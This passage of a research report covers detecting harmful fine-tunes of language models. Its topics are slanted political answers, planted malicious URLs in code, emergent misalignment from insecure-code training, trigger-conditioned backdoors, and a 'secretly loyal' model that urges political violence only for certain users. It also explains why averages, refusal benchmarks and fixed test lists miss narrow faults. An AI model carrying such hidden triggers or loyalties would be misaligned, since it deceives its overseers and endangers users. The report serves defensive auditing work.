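Combining the two comparisons would help. Suppose a magazine fine-tunes a model on its satirical columns, and negative answers about Clinton rise from 5% to 30%. If negative answers about a comparable Republican rise by about the same amount, the model has probably just learned to be rude about politicians. If they don't rise, the change is specific to Clinton, or at least to her side. But the tester would have to find a fair counterpart, and two politicians rarely have equally good or bad records. An honest model would give more negative answers about a politician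 who had gone to prison for bribery than about one who had not.

Refusals also need checking. *Poli-Bias* (2026) compares how models analyze legally equivalent scenarios involving different countries. In 22.3% of pairs, one model, Qwen3.5-122B, rejected the scenario's premise for only one of the two countries. A chatbot that discussed every local politician except the mayor would also be treating her differently, but a rater with only three labels would probably mark its refusals as neutral.

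Some customers want a slanted model. For example, a political party might reasonably fine-tune a chatbot to argue for its candidate. Anthropic says businesses that use its models through the API can set them up to reflect their own values, within its usage policy. Even with strong statistical evidence of a slant, the provider would still have to determine whether users had been told about it.

### The scorer's own slant

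The model that rates the answers may itself be biased. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into the same 450 news sentences and asked seven models whether each sentence was positive, neutral or negative toward the person named. A reliable rater's labels would not depend on the name, so the researchers measured inconsistency as the average entropy of the labels, which is zero when every name gets the same label and grows as the labels become more mixed. All seven models were inconsistent in all six languages tested. On average they rated sentences about left-wing and centrist politicians more favorably than the same sentences about right-wing ones, and larger models generally showed stronger biases.

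One of the seven was GPT-4o mini, which is also the rater in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*. Any difference the paper finds between left-wing and right-wing figures may therefore come partly from the rater.

Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model on the same person removes part of the problem, since the same rater bias affects both sets of answers. But the rater can still miss negative answers. If it recognized only half of those about Clinton, the rates in the worked example would fall from 5% and 30% to 2.5% and 15%, and the number of questions needed per model would rise from about 35 to about 79.

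Elbouanani and colleagues reduced but did not eliminate the inconsistency by replacing the politicians' names with fictional but plausible ones. A tester could replace the names in the answers the same way before rating them. This would work less well for Clinton, because a passage about a secretary of state, Benghazi and a private email server would identify her whatever name it used.

Using several raters is another safeguard. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade its paired requests and checked a sample with other models. Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 92% of the time and with Claude Opus 4.1 94% of the time on whether a pair was even-handed, whereas human raters in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes accepted pairs in which both answers were helpful but one was noticeably more persuasive,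 while Claude marked them as uneven. A mild slant against one politician might look much the same, so some raters could miss it. Agreement between models is also weak evidence that they are right, because Elbouanani and colleagues found the same political leanings in models from several companies.

People can also rate the answers, as long as they don't all share the same politics. Harrison (2025) describes a study by Andrew Hall of Stanford and two coauthors in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in models' discussion of contentious topics. When raters from both parties see a slant, it is harder to dismiss as one side's prejudice. With 43 questions and two models, each person would read 86 answers, which is manageable for one suspicious model but not for every fine-tuning job a provider receives.

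## Web addresses swapped in generated code

The slant against Clinton was visible in the wording of the answers, but in another experiment by Pelrine and colleagues, the only harmful part of an answer was a web address. They fine-tuned GPT-4 on 35 programming questions with sample answers, after changing every web address in them to lead to one site. The site was a harmless placeholder, examplesite.com, but in a real attack it could deliver a virus or collect the data that a program sends out. OpenAI's filter for training data let the file through.

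The researchers then tested the model by hand. They asked it a question from the training file, about downloading and unzipping a file in Python, and then asked the same question three times about C, which was not in the training file. The chosen address appeared in the Python answer and in two of the three C answers. The third used examples.com, which Pelrine and colleagues describe as the normal choice.

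Four tests are too few to estimate how often the model would swap the address, which it did in three of them. Only the three C answers tested anything new, and two swaps in three answers are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 9% to 99%. All three C answers were responses to one question, so they are not evidence of how the model would handle a different request, such as one to call a weather service. The paper doesn't report the base model's answers to the two questions. The tests do show that a model can carry the address over to a question it was not trained on, after very little training. In two of the three affected answers, the model also told the user to replace the address, so a careful reader would have removed it. Pelrine and colleagues were more concerned about people who copy and paste in a hurry.

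### Why a refusal benchmark misses it

A question about downloading a file is harmless, unlike the requests in a refusal benchmark, so the model should answer it. The code it writes may even do what the user wanted. The only harmful part is the swapped web address, and a judge looking for violence or criminal advice has no reason to flag it.

*Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2025) measured how often general moderation tools recognize such answers. The researchers started from known scam sites, had language models write ordinary programming requests on the same subjects, and collected the answers that contained malicious addresses. Nobody had planted these addresses, and the models had presumably picked them up from web pages in their training data. Seven models released in 2025 produced malicious code for 12.9% to 47.3% of 1,377 requests. These rates are far higher than in normal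 use because the researchers had kept only requests that drew malicious addresses from all four models they tested first.

OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of the 3,452 malicious outputs, and Llama Guard 3 flagged 291, or 8.4%. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails caught at most 0.7% for any model. Yet every one of these outputs contained an address known to commercial services that track dangerous websites, which is how the researchers identified them. In November 2024, a ChatGPT user lost about $2,500 in cryptocurrency after running code that sent his wallet's private key to a scam site.

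### Comparing the answer with the request

Input-output comparison would catch some of these addresses by looking for content the user neither supplied nor needed. For code, the checker lists every host (the site name in a web address), package and file path in the answer, removes those that were in the request, and looks up the rest.

Suppose a user asks for a Python script that downloads a sales file from data.shop.example, adds up the sales and saves the result as totals.csv. The script works, but it also fetches a small helper file from cdn.tools.example. Internet standards reserve names ending in ".example" for documentation, so neither site can exist.

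| Item in the answer | In the request? | Known source? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host data.shop.example | Yes | Not needed | Removed from the list |
| File totals.csv | Yes | Not needed | Removed from the list |
| Package requests | No | Long established on PyPI, the public registry of Python packages | Passes |
| Package pandas | No | Long established on PyPI | Passes |
| File /tmp/sales.csv | No | Standard folder for temporary files | Passes |
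| Host cdn.tools.example | No | None | Needs an explanation |

Listing hosts is better than listing full addresses, because one site can appear under many addresses. The four models that Chen and colleagues tested first shared 1,119 malicious addresses but 2,029 malicious domains.

This check would have worked poorly on GPT-4. When a user asks how to download a file in C without naming one, the model has to make up an address, so all four answers contained a host that was not in the request. Looking up the hosts would not have helped much either. The standards reserve example.com for documentation, but not examples.com or examplesite.com, so a strict checker would have flagged the unaffected answer along with the other three.

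### Whether the same host comes back

A stronger test is whether an unfamiliar host recurs in the fine-tuned model's answers to unrelated requests and never appears in the base model's answers. The requests must call for a web address, and they must be unrelated because a legitimate host will also recur in answers about one service. This applies the idea of behavioral diffing with only a script that counts hosts.

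For example, a tester might send the same 200 requests to both models and find that a particular host appears in 20 of the fine-tuned model's answers and none of the base model's. If fine-tuning had made no difference, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 800,000 tries by Fisher's exact test. If the answers contained 300 different hosts, the tester would multiply this probability by 300 to account for the added chances of a false alarm, which gives about 0.0003. With that correction, a host absent from the base model's answers would have to appear in at least 14 of the fine-tuned model's to stand out. Three appearances would be weak evidence, because all three would come from the same model by luck about a quarter of the time.

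Pelrine and colleagues' model would probably have failed this test. Even if it had used the chosen address only 9% of the time, that would have meant about 18 uses on average in 200 download requests, assuming it responded to them all as it did to the question about C.

The comparison with the base model is essential because ordinary models also repeat strange names. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, collected 199,840 answers to programming questions from five recent models and found 104 nonexistent package names that all five had produced. Recurrence alone is therefore weak evidence that somebody planted a name. But the comparison shows only what fine-tuning added. If the base model already recommends a scam site, the site will appear in both sets of answers and the test will not flag it.

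The most likely false alarm comes from a company's own server. If a software company fine-tunes a model on its own code, the model will probably often mention the company's package server, which the base model would not mention. The provider could ask the customer for a list of its hosts. A dishonest customer could put a malicious site on that list, but the provider would then have a short list of sites to investigate and a record of who had vouched for them.

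### How often link and package checks are wrong

Checkers can look up a package in a registry, which lists every package available to install from it. Churilov checked each name against the live registries using two methods, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, and found that 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages the models mentioned did not exist. Earlier versions of the study used saved lists of package names and reported rates about a quarter higher. For one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, the new checks removed 296 of the original 1,394 flags. In 189 of these cases, the code was correct but loaded the package under a different name from the one in the registry. For example, Python programs load the image library Pillow as PIL. Only 51 were packages that already existed but were missing from the saved lists.

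A package can exist and still be dangerous. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) examined 179 cases in which a classifier had flagged a package name suggested by coding models that run on a user's own computer. Half of the packages did not exist. The other half had suspicious registry entries, but a check for existence alone would have passed them. Some of the flags may be mistakes, since one of the names belongs to a Mozilla project. The gap in existence checks matters more for planted names, because a package can do no harm until somebody has registered it. A careful checker would also look at a package's age and history. At least 23 of the names suggested by Churilov's models had once belonged to packages that the registries removed as malware.

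Websites are harder to check because no registry lists the trustworthy ones, and lists of malicious sites are incomplete. Chen and colleagues counted 7,134 malicious addresses in answers to requests that did not mention a scam site. The two scam databases they had started from contained only 2,683 of them, and the researchers found the rest with three other detection services. New sites can operate for some time before any list includes them, and a site set up for a single attack might never appear on one. The lists also include some safe sites, such as legitimate sites that were hijacked but that their owners have since recovered.

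### Summaries and translations

A checker has much more to compare when the task comes with a source text. *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (2026) describes two established methods. One classifies each summary sentence by whether it follows from the source, and the other checks whether the people, places and organizations in the summary appear in the source.

If the town's news chatbot summarized the minutes of a council meeting and added that the mayor was under investigation for fraud, the first method could flag the sentence. The second probably could not, since the mayor's name would be in the minutes. Pelrine and colleagues saw something similar when an assistant summarizing Clinton's Wikipedia article claimed that her religious views had met with skepticism, which the article did not say. The cause was an instruction they had hidden in the document, not fine-tuning,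 but a checker would face the same task.

Automatic checkers make many mistakes at this. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compared existing checkers with human labels on four sets of summaries. It scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad summaries caught and the share of good ones passed. Random guessing scores 50%. No checker averaged above 78%, and the best score was 68.8% on the hardest set, which used articles chosen because checkers disagreed about them.

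Tamber and colleagues raised this to 84% by showing the judge human notes on other summaries of the same article. The judge still missed 74 of 396 bad summaries and flagged 27 of 203 good ones. Such notes would not exist for a document that a user had just uploaded. If one summary in 100 contained a planted claim, a checker with the same error rates would flag about 1,400 of every 10,000 summaries, and only about 81 of those would be bad. Ordinary summaries are probably easier to judge than this set, and newer models may be better judges, so error rates in practice could be lower.

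Checking each sentence separately helps. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, found evidence that people often call a summary faithful when most of its sentences are, although one unsupported sentence should be enough to fail it. They reviewed by hand 78 sentences that five language models had all flagged in summaries people had approved, and found that 61 were unsupported. A human reader could likewise miss a single false claim about the mayor in an otherwise accurate summary.

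Errors accumulate over a long text. Individual models in the study misjudged between 10% and 29% of sentences. If a judge wrongly flagged one good sentence in ten, a faithful summary of eight sentences would have a 57% chance of at least one false alarm. Requiring several judges to agree would reduce false alarms but let more bad sentences through.

Altered claims are harder to catch than added ones. According to *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), checkers can detect a swapped name or a dropped "not", but still have trouble with shifted quantities, reversed causes and events in the wrong order. *FACTWASH* (2026) tests a checker for another kind of change, rewrites that present hearsay as fact, as a chatbot would if it stated a rival's accusation against the mayor as established. On 4,800 sentences from news summaries, the checker blocked 37.5% of those that all three human annotators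 had considered clean, partly because a news summary can reasonably leave out "according to the AP".

Most of these checks look only at what the summary contains. If a model left out every favorable fact about the mayor, each remaining sentence would still follow from the source. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) measured both accuracy and coverage by comparing models' answers with a complete list of the relevant facts. Grok 4.3 was the most accurate model in Portuguese but covered only 46% of the relevant facts. An auditor could check coverage too, but summaries are supposed to leave things out, so the auditor would have to show that the model omitted more about the mayor than about other people. Coverage is easier to check in a translation, which should include everything in the source and add nothing.

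### When there is nothing to compare

Some code is harmful because it leaves something out. If a programming assistant writes code that stores passwords without protecting them, the code may contain no unfamiliar host, package or file, so listing these would not reveal the fault. Finding it requires knowing what the code should have included. Static analyzers, which scan code for known weaknesses without running it, are designed to find such faults. This kind of fault matters most in models trained on insecure code.

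The analyzers often disagree with people and with each other. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026), human reviewers checked each model-written code sample for one particular weakness and judged 61% of the samples secure. The analyzer Semgrep agreed with the reviewers on 65% of the samples and CodeQL on 61%. A tool that called every sample secure would also have agreed on 61%. *PurpCode* (2025) gives an example in which another analyzer, CodeGuru, caught a flaw that could let a program use up a computer's resources, while CodeQL missed it and reported a minor problem with a variable instead.

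Opinion questions, such as how Clinton compares with other secretaries of state, cause a different problem. The answer needs facts and judgments that the user did not supply, and no single text determines which ones to include. A checker could compare individual facts with an encyclopedia, but a slanted answer may contain only true facts. The better method is still to ask the fine-tuned model many such questions and compare its answers with the base model's.

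### Checking answers in live use

Since a malicious address may appear only in rare situations, a provider might want to check every answer before sending it. Chen and colleagues recommend this for web addresses and knew of no commercial model that did it at the time. The check should be a separate program. When they gave GPT-4o web search and told it to verify the safety of its own links, its rate of malicious code fell only from 50.0% to 29.4%. A model fine-tuned to insert malicious addresses would be even less suited to checking its own answers.

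Looking up the hosts and packages in one answer takes little time, but the lookups add up across many answers. Churilov limited requests to one per second for each host, and the two rounds of checks on 2,464 names took about two and a half hours. A busy coding service could produce that many names very quickly, so it would need its own copy of the registry, refreshed often. Checking summaries sentence by sentence takes more computation because a language model has to read the source for every judgment. Comparing live answers with the base model's would mean generating each answer twice, so it makes more sense to run that comparison on test requests before release.

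Live checking also affects users' privacy. Sending a host name to an outside blocklist service can reveal what a user is working on, so a provider would do better to download the list and search it on its own servers. The recurrence test requires a record of past answers, which may contain confidential code. A provider could keep only the host names and a count of each, although even the name of a company's internal server may be confidential.

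## Models trained on insecure code

Models trained to write insecure code provide the best evidence that a general check can catch a narrow fault. Some of them also give hostile or dangerous answers on subjects unrelated to programming, and a few ordinary questions are enough to bring these out.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025; later version in *Nature*, January 2026), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming requests paired with code that contained security flaws. The users in these examples had not asked for flaws, and the answers did not warn about them. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, according to a press summary by Nature Asia.

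The researchers then asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as how to make money quickly or what it would wish for. About 20% of the answers were misaligned, meaning harmful, deceptive or hostile to people, while the original GPT-4o gave no such answers. In the misaligned answers, the model praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice or argued that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues use the term "emergent misalignment" for this spread of bad behavior from a narrow task to unrelated subjects.

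### How easily a fixed test finds it

The 20% figure is probably too high as a general estimate, because Betley and colleagues picked the eight questions for their interesting answers. On 48 questions they had preregistered, the rate was 6%, as Schreiber and Goldstein note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026). A referee pointed out in *Nature*'s *Peer Review File* that every model except GPT-4o had a rate of around 3% or less on those 48.

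Even these lower rates are high enough for a short test to detect. If a tester asked each of the 48 questions once, the chance of at least one misaligned answer would be about 95% at a rate of 6%, and about 77% at a rate of 3%. These models are easier to catch than the hypothetical model in the coverage calculation because almost any question can set off their misbehavior. The hypothetical model misbehaved 70% of the time when its condition held, but only one prompt in 10,000 met the condition, so a list of 330 prompts had a 2.3% chance of exposing it.

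A refusal benchmark may not be the best test for models trained on insecure code, because Betley and colleagues distinguished them from jailbroken models, which no longer refuse harmful requests. Other published tests can work. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the GPT-4o experiment, the model trained on insecure code scored 19.5 percentage points lower on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods.

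Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, asked four large models the eight questions and collected 30 answers to each. GPT-4o scored the answers from 0 to 100, where 100 is best.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 (235 billion parameters) | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
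| Qwen3.5 (397 billion parameters) | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Training on insecure code lowered every score by at least 25 points. But training on harmless, secure code lowered Qwen3's score by 11 points, so a provider that blocked any model with a noticeable drop would also block some honest programmers. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, Costa and Vicente found no statistically detectable loss in any of the four models trained on insecure code, so a customer who checked only general ability would have missed the change.

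Smaller models show the effect less reliably. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models, from 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, on secure code and, separately, on insecure code. They then had each version complete 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both above 200 billion parameters, gave significantly worse completions after insecure code than after secure code in both of two training runs. Three other models did worse in one run.

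The size threshold may depend on how researchers train and test the models. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained four models of 27 to 32 billion parameters on insecure code and found an average harmfulness score of 27.7 out of 100 on 2,000 prompts from real users. With the same content, training examples written as requests for advice produced more misalignment than examples written as code, and changing the format cut the rate by 52.5% on average. Similarly, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, but that this apparent cure depended largely on the length of the answers in the training data.

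Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and found that the broad misalignment usually appeared late. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure coding skill after 8 of 40 steps, while its answers to general prompts were still no worse than those of the model trained on secure code. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it and kept at least 90% of the skill. They recommend early stopping as a safeguard, which makes sense for a customer who wants the skill for a good purpose. But a programming assistant saved at that point would still write insecure code, and a general safety check would have no broad misbehavior to find.

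### When users ask for insecure code

Betley and colleagues ran two controls. In the first, they trained a model on the same programming requests paired with secure code, and it did not become broadly misaligned. In the second, the answers contained the same flawed code, but users requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. That model did not become broadly misaligned either, so flawed code alone does not cause the effect.

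Their explanation is that a well-meaning assistant might write flawed code for a teacher, whereas flawed code that nobody requested suggests bad intent. On this view, training strengthens whatever character would most plausibly have produced the examples. One of the *Nature* referees objected that the result might have less to do with intentions, because the requests in the teaching examples contain a lot of harmless context and the model may have tied the flawed code to it.

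A later experiment gives the objection some support. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the teaching examples and got almost no misaligned answers to the eight questions as usually worded. When the same questions came with a note about preparing class materials for legitimate purposes, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. A GPT-4.1 model trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with either wording. GPT-4o gave only 0.3% misaligned answers with the classroom wording, which is closer to what the original study would suggest. The teaching purpose therefore seems to have prevented the broad effect in GPT-4o but partly hidden it in GPT-4.1.

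### A broad fault behind a narrow condition

In another version of the experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. The model's misaligned answers to unrelated questions also depended on the phrase, so the model would appear normal in a test without it. Testers face the same problem with the GPT-3.5 model that complied with harmful requests only when they included a secret phrase.

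Dubiński and colleagues measured a trigger of this type in GPT-4.1. Some training examples contained answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, always in one unusual format, and the rest were harmless. When the researchers asked for its name in that format, the model claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time. In the same format, 11% of its answers to the eight questions were misaligned. Without the format, they found nothing unusual.

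A model can acquire a trigger that nobody planted. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, as might happen when a company combines data from several teams. They asked the eight questions normally and then with an instruction to answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the coding examples.

| Training data | Model | Misaligned answers, usual form | Misaligned answers, with a cue from training |
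|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code only | GPT-4o | 20% | 65% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless conversation | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless conversation | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless conversations | GPT-4o | about 0.1% or less | 0.41% |
| Insecure code for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near zero | 7.1% |

If a tester asked the mixed GPT-4o model each of the eight questions 100 times, it would give at most about three misaligned answers to the usual form and about 178 to the Python form. The result was much the same when insecure code made up 90% of the mix, with less than 0.4% of answers to the usual form misaligned. Further training on 10,000 harmless conversations helped far more than mixing, since it lowered the rate even with the Python cue.

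The misbehavior is still broad once the cue is present. The model will give bad answers about money, history or relationships, so the tester only has to guess the cue. Dubiński and colleagues argue that someone who has not seen the training data is unlikely to guess it. But a provider of hosted fine-tuning has the data and could put its standard questions into the format of the customer's own examples, as Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend for refusal benchmarks. That would probably have exposed the mixed models above. It would work less well against a phrase that appeared in only a handful of examples, unless the provider noticed the phrase first.

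The cues that trigger misbehavior can also be hard to predict from the training data. Inoculation prompting, a defense against emergent misalignment, adds an instruction to the training examples that makes the bad answers look expected, so that the model does not learn to give them by default. Anthropic has used it in training Claude. When Dubiński and colleagues tried it on the Hitler examples, most of the models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler without the instruction, but did so close to 100% of the time with it. Some also made the claim when given the opposite instruction, never to adopt an unexpected character.

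### Why harmful training tends to spread

A model can learn to write insecure code in at least two ways. It can start behaving badly in general, or it can learn to behave badly only when writing code. Soligo, Turner, Rajamanoharan and Nanda found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026) that training favors the first, even though the second seems the smaller change.

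*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) summarizes Soligo and colleagues' finding that the general solution is more efficient and more stable. More efficient means that it fits the training examples better for a change of the same size to the model, and more stable means that it loses less of that fit when the model is slightly disturbed. To get a narrow model, Soligo and colleagues added a training penalty for changing the model's behavior outside the harmful subject. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty, so a customer who uploads a file of bad advice should usually expect some of the harmful behavior to spread to other subjects.

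How far it spreads can be surprisingly regular. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five open models on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports and measured how often they gave unsafe advice on other subjects, including cooking and home repairs. Let $p_{in}$ be the rate on the training subject and $p_{out}$ the rate on another subject. For each pair of subjects, the models fell close to a line

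$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{out}) = \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{in}),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the pair. With illustrative values of $\alpha = -0.5$ and $\beta = 0.6$, a model that gave unsafe medical advice half the time would give unsafe home-repair advice about 31% of the time. If the medical rate rose to 90%, the home-repair rate would rise to about 61%.

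The relationship held across learning rates, training lengths and amounts of data, so changing these settings mostly reduced the spread only by also weakening the behavior on the training subject. It held better for some models than others. Predictions for a model left out of the fit were good for sycophancy (excessive flattery) but only moderately good for unsafe advice. Sycophancy was also about as common on new subjects as on the training subject. This is encouraging for general checks, because a strong fault of either kind on one subject should be visible on others.

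Mukherjee and colleagues weakened the link between unsafe medical advice and unsafe advice on other subjects by changing which layers of a model they trained. They updated only the last three layers of one model and updated the first three layers of another. Both models gave unsafe medical advice at the same rate, but the first gave less unsafe advice on other subjects.

Li and colleagues explain the spread by similarity to the training data. They ran each test prompt through the base model, recorded the model's internal activations, and measured how far these were from the average for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training data, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance grew. It was close to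 zero for the base models. When they instead instructed the base models to act evil, harmfulness had no consistent link with distance. They conclude that emergent misalignment is not simply a switch to an evil character.

A provider could use this to choose its test prompts. It already has the customer's training file and the base model, so it could add the prompts nearest to the file to its standard list. Li and colleagues did not try this as a safety check.

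### When the behavior stays in its setting

The instructions that accompany the training examples also matter. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small open models on four behaviors, including sycophancy, exploiting flaws in coding tests, and a habit of mentioning goblins. They used 15 system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, and trained a separate model for each combination of base model, behavior and prompt, 120 in total. For each one, they subtracted the behavior's average rate under other prompts from its rate under the training prompt. A large difference meant the behavior had stayed confined to the prompt it was trained with.

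Behavior learned under a plain prompt, such as one telling the model to be a helpful assistant, spread widely, while behavior learned under some of the other prompts stayed confined to those prompts. The further a prompt moved the model's internal state from its default, the more confined the behavior was, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. These are small models and mostly mild behaviors, but the result suggests that if a customer's examples all begin with the same system prompt, the provider should test the model both with and without that prompt.

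Zhao and colleagues were also able to confine a behavior deliberately by penalizing changes to how the model answers under other prompts. They wanted to stop unwanted habits from spreading, but a penalty like this would also stop the spread that lets general checks detect a harmful model. Customers of hosted services may have no way to add such a penalty because the service runs the training, but someone training an open model on their own computers could add one.

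Misbehavior can also spread to one kind of task without spreading to others. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* describes models fine-tuned on synthetic records of an AI agent using software tools. The models misbehaved more when acting as agents, but not on broad tests of misalignment. A provider that tested such a model only through conversation would probably approve it.

### Which fine-tunes a general check should catch

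A general safety check is most likely to catch misbehavior when the training file consists mostly of plainly harmful answers to ordinary requests. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, and all 12 became significantly worse on their general test, including small models that insecure code had barely affected. The damage appeared early in training, so stopping soon enough to hide it would have meant losing much of what the model had learned. The outcome is less certain for insecure code. A large model trained on it to the end would probably fail an open-ended test, while a small or briefly trained one might pass.

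The faulty programming assistant described earlier, which goes wrong only when storing passwords, would be harder to catch. Its training file would contain good code for everything else, much like the recipes Dubiński and colleagues used, in which only the fish dishes contained a poisonous ingredient. When poisonous recipes made up 20% of the examples, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the usual eight questions. It gave some when the questions mentioned the sea or fishing. For example, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip rather than a road trip.

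A slant against one person has the same structure, since the model gives bad answers about the mayor and good ones about everybody else. At most 2.6% of the examples in the files that Pelrine and colleagues used against Clinton were hostile, a much smaller share than the poisonous recipes. A partisan answer is also weaker evidence of a malicious character than a poisoned recipe, because many people who dislike one politician are honest and kind about everything else, and a model has read a great deal of their writing. Training on partisan answers may therefore do little to make the model worse in general. The one published conversation with the anti-Trump model is consistent with this, since the model still praised Clinton.

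Lamerton and Roger's secretly loyal model is even harder for a general check to catch, because it was designed to misbehave only where one politician is concerned, without becoming broadly misaligned.

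## A hidden loyalty to one politician

Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned the 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameter versions of Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an open chat model from Alibaba. The resulting models encourage users to commit extreme acts, such as political violence or sabotage, that would help one politician, whom the paper calls A. They do this only for users who have already voiced extreme views in A's favor.

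The paper's examples from the 7B model show how narrow the behavior is. When a user hints at violence on A's behalf, the model endorses the idea and describes next steps. When a frustrated supporter asks what an ordinary person can do for A, the model suggests joining political organizations and campaigning lawfully. When a user hints at extreme acts for a different politician, it refuses.

Mentioning the politician is therefore not enough to trigger the model's loyal behavior, which is the main difference from the GPT-4 models slanted against Clinton. A few dozen neutral questions can expose a slant like that, but the same questions about A would probably get only ordinary answers.

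To measure the behavior, Lamerton and Roger had Grok-4 write new test conversations, since other models had written the training data. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then checked each conversation turn by turn for any encouragement of extreme acts in A's favor.

| Model | Misbehaved when the condition held | Behaved when the user was not extreme | Behaved when the politician was not A | Average divergence from base model |
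|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 70.0% | 98.0% | 99% | 0.0019 nats |
| 7B | 69.5% | 98.5% | 100% | 0.0043 nats |
| 32B | 70.0% | 97.5% | 100% | 0.0040 nats |
| 7B, no counterexamples | 77.0% | 78.0% | 81% | 0.0052 nats |

The two middle columns show what Lamerton and Roger call selectivity. Each percentage is based on 200 conversations, or 100 for the other politicians. The researchers agreed with the judge on 45 of the 50 conversations they labeled by hand. In the other five, the judge had wrongly flagged misbehavior, so the true rates are probably slightly lower.

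The model in the last row, whose training data contained no examples of when to refuse, was much less precise. It misbehaved in 39 of 100 conversations in which users held extreme views against A, and in 19 of 100 about other politicians, though judging by the hand labels the second number is probably nearer 13. Most of these errors involved politicians who resembled A. For one of them it misbehaved in nine of 17 conversations, and for another in none of 11. A tester who tried the wrong politician might still have found this model's loyalty, but would almost certainly have missed it in the other three models.

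### What an average can hide

The last column of the table compares each model with its base model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. At each point in an answer, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). If the base model gives token $v$ the probability $P(v)$ and the fine-tuned model gives it $Q(v)$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence at that point is

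$$\sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}.$$

It is zero when the two models agree exactly, and it is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. Lamerton and Roger averaged it over all tokens and got less than 0.006 nats for each of the four models.

On ordinary chat, the loyal models typically diverged from their base models by about 0.005 nats. If the next word can only be "yes" or "no", that is the divergence between a base model that gives each a 50% chance and a fine-tuned model that gives them 55% and 45%.

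The average can be this small even if the two models differ greatly in rare conversations. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 met the activation condition, and the models differed there by 2 nats per token, an enormous gap. That would add 0.0002 to the average, less than a twentieth of the 7B model's figure. An average safety score over a broad list of prompts dilutes a narrow fault in the same way. The low figure was also partly by design, because the training had penalized divergence on WildChat.

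Average divergence can also rise without the loyalty getting stronger. Lamerton and Roger trained three more 7B models on files in which only 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the examples were poisoned and the rest were ordinary chat. These models diverged from the base model by 0.021 to 0.024 nats, about five times as much as the main 7B model, but their loyalty was slightly weaker, with misbehavior rates of 55.5% to 64.5%. The extra divergence probably came from the extra training on ordinary chat. A bank's honest fine-tune would presumably raise the average too, so a provider that capped it could block the bank's model and approve the loyal one.

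### Five levels of auditor knowledge

A real auditor would not know about A, so Lamerton and Roger tested how much an auditor has to know in advance to find the loyalty.

| Level | What the auditor knows | What the auditor looks for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | Any hidden objective |
| 2 | Models can also have secret loyalties | The politician, the condition and the behavior |
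| 3 | Level 2, plus the condition | The politician and the behavior |
| 4 | Level 2, plus the politician | The condition and the behavior |
| 5 | The politician and the condition | Confirmation |

At each level they tried five fixed techniques. In one, they asked the model directly about its loyalty. In two others, they wrote the start of its answer, either as an ordinary reply or as private notes, and let it continue. In the fourth, they removed the chat format and had it complete a sentence about a secret loyalty. In the fifth, they wrote an opening message and let the model write both sides of the conversation from there. Each technique used ten prompts, run three times each, for 30 answers.

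Answers that revealed the loyalty, out of 150 at each level:

| Model | Levels 1, 2 and 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
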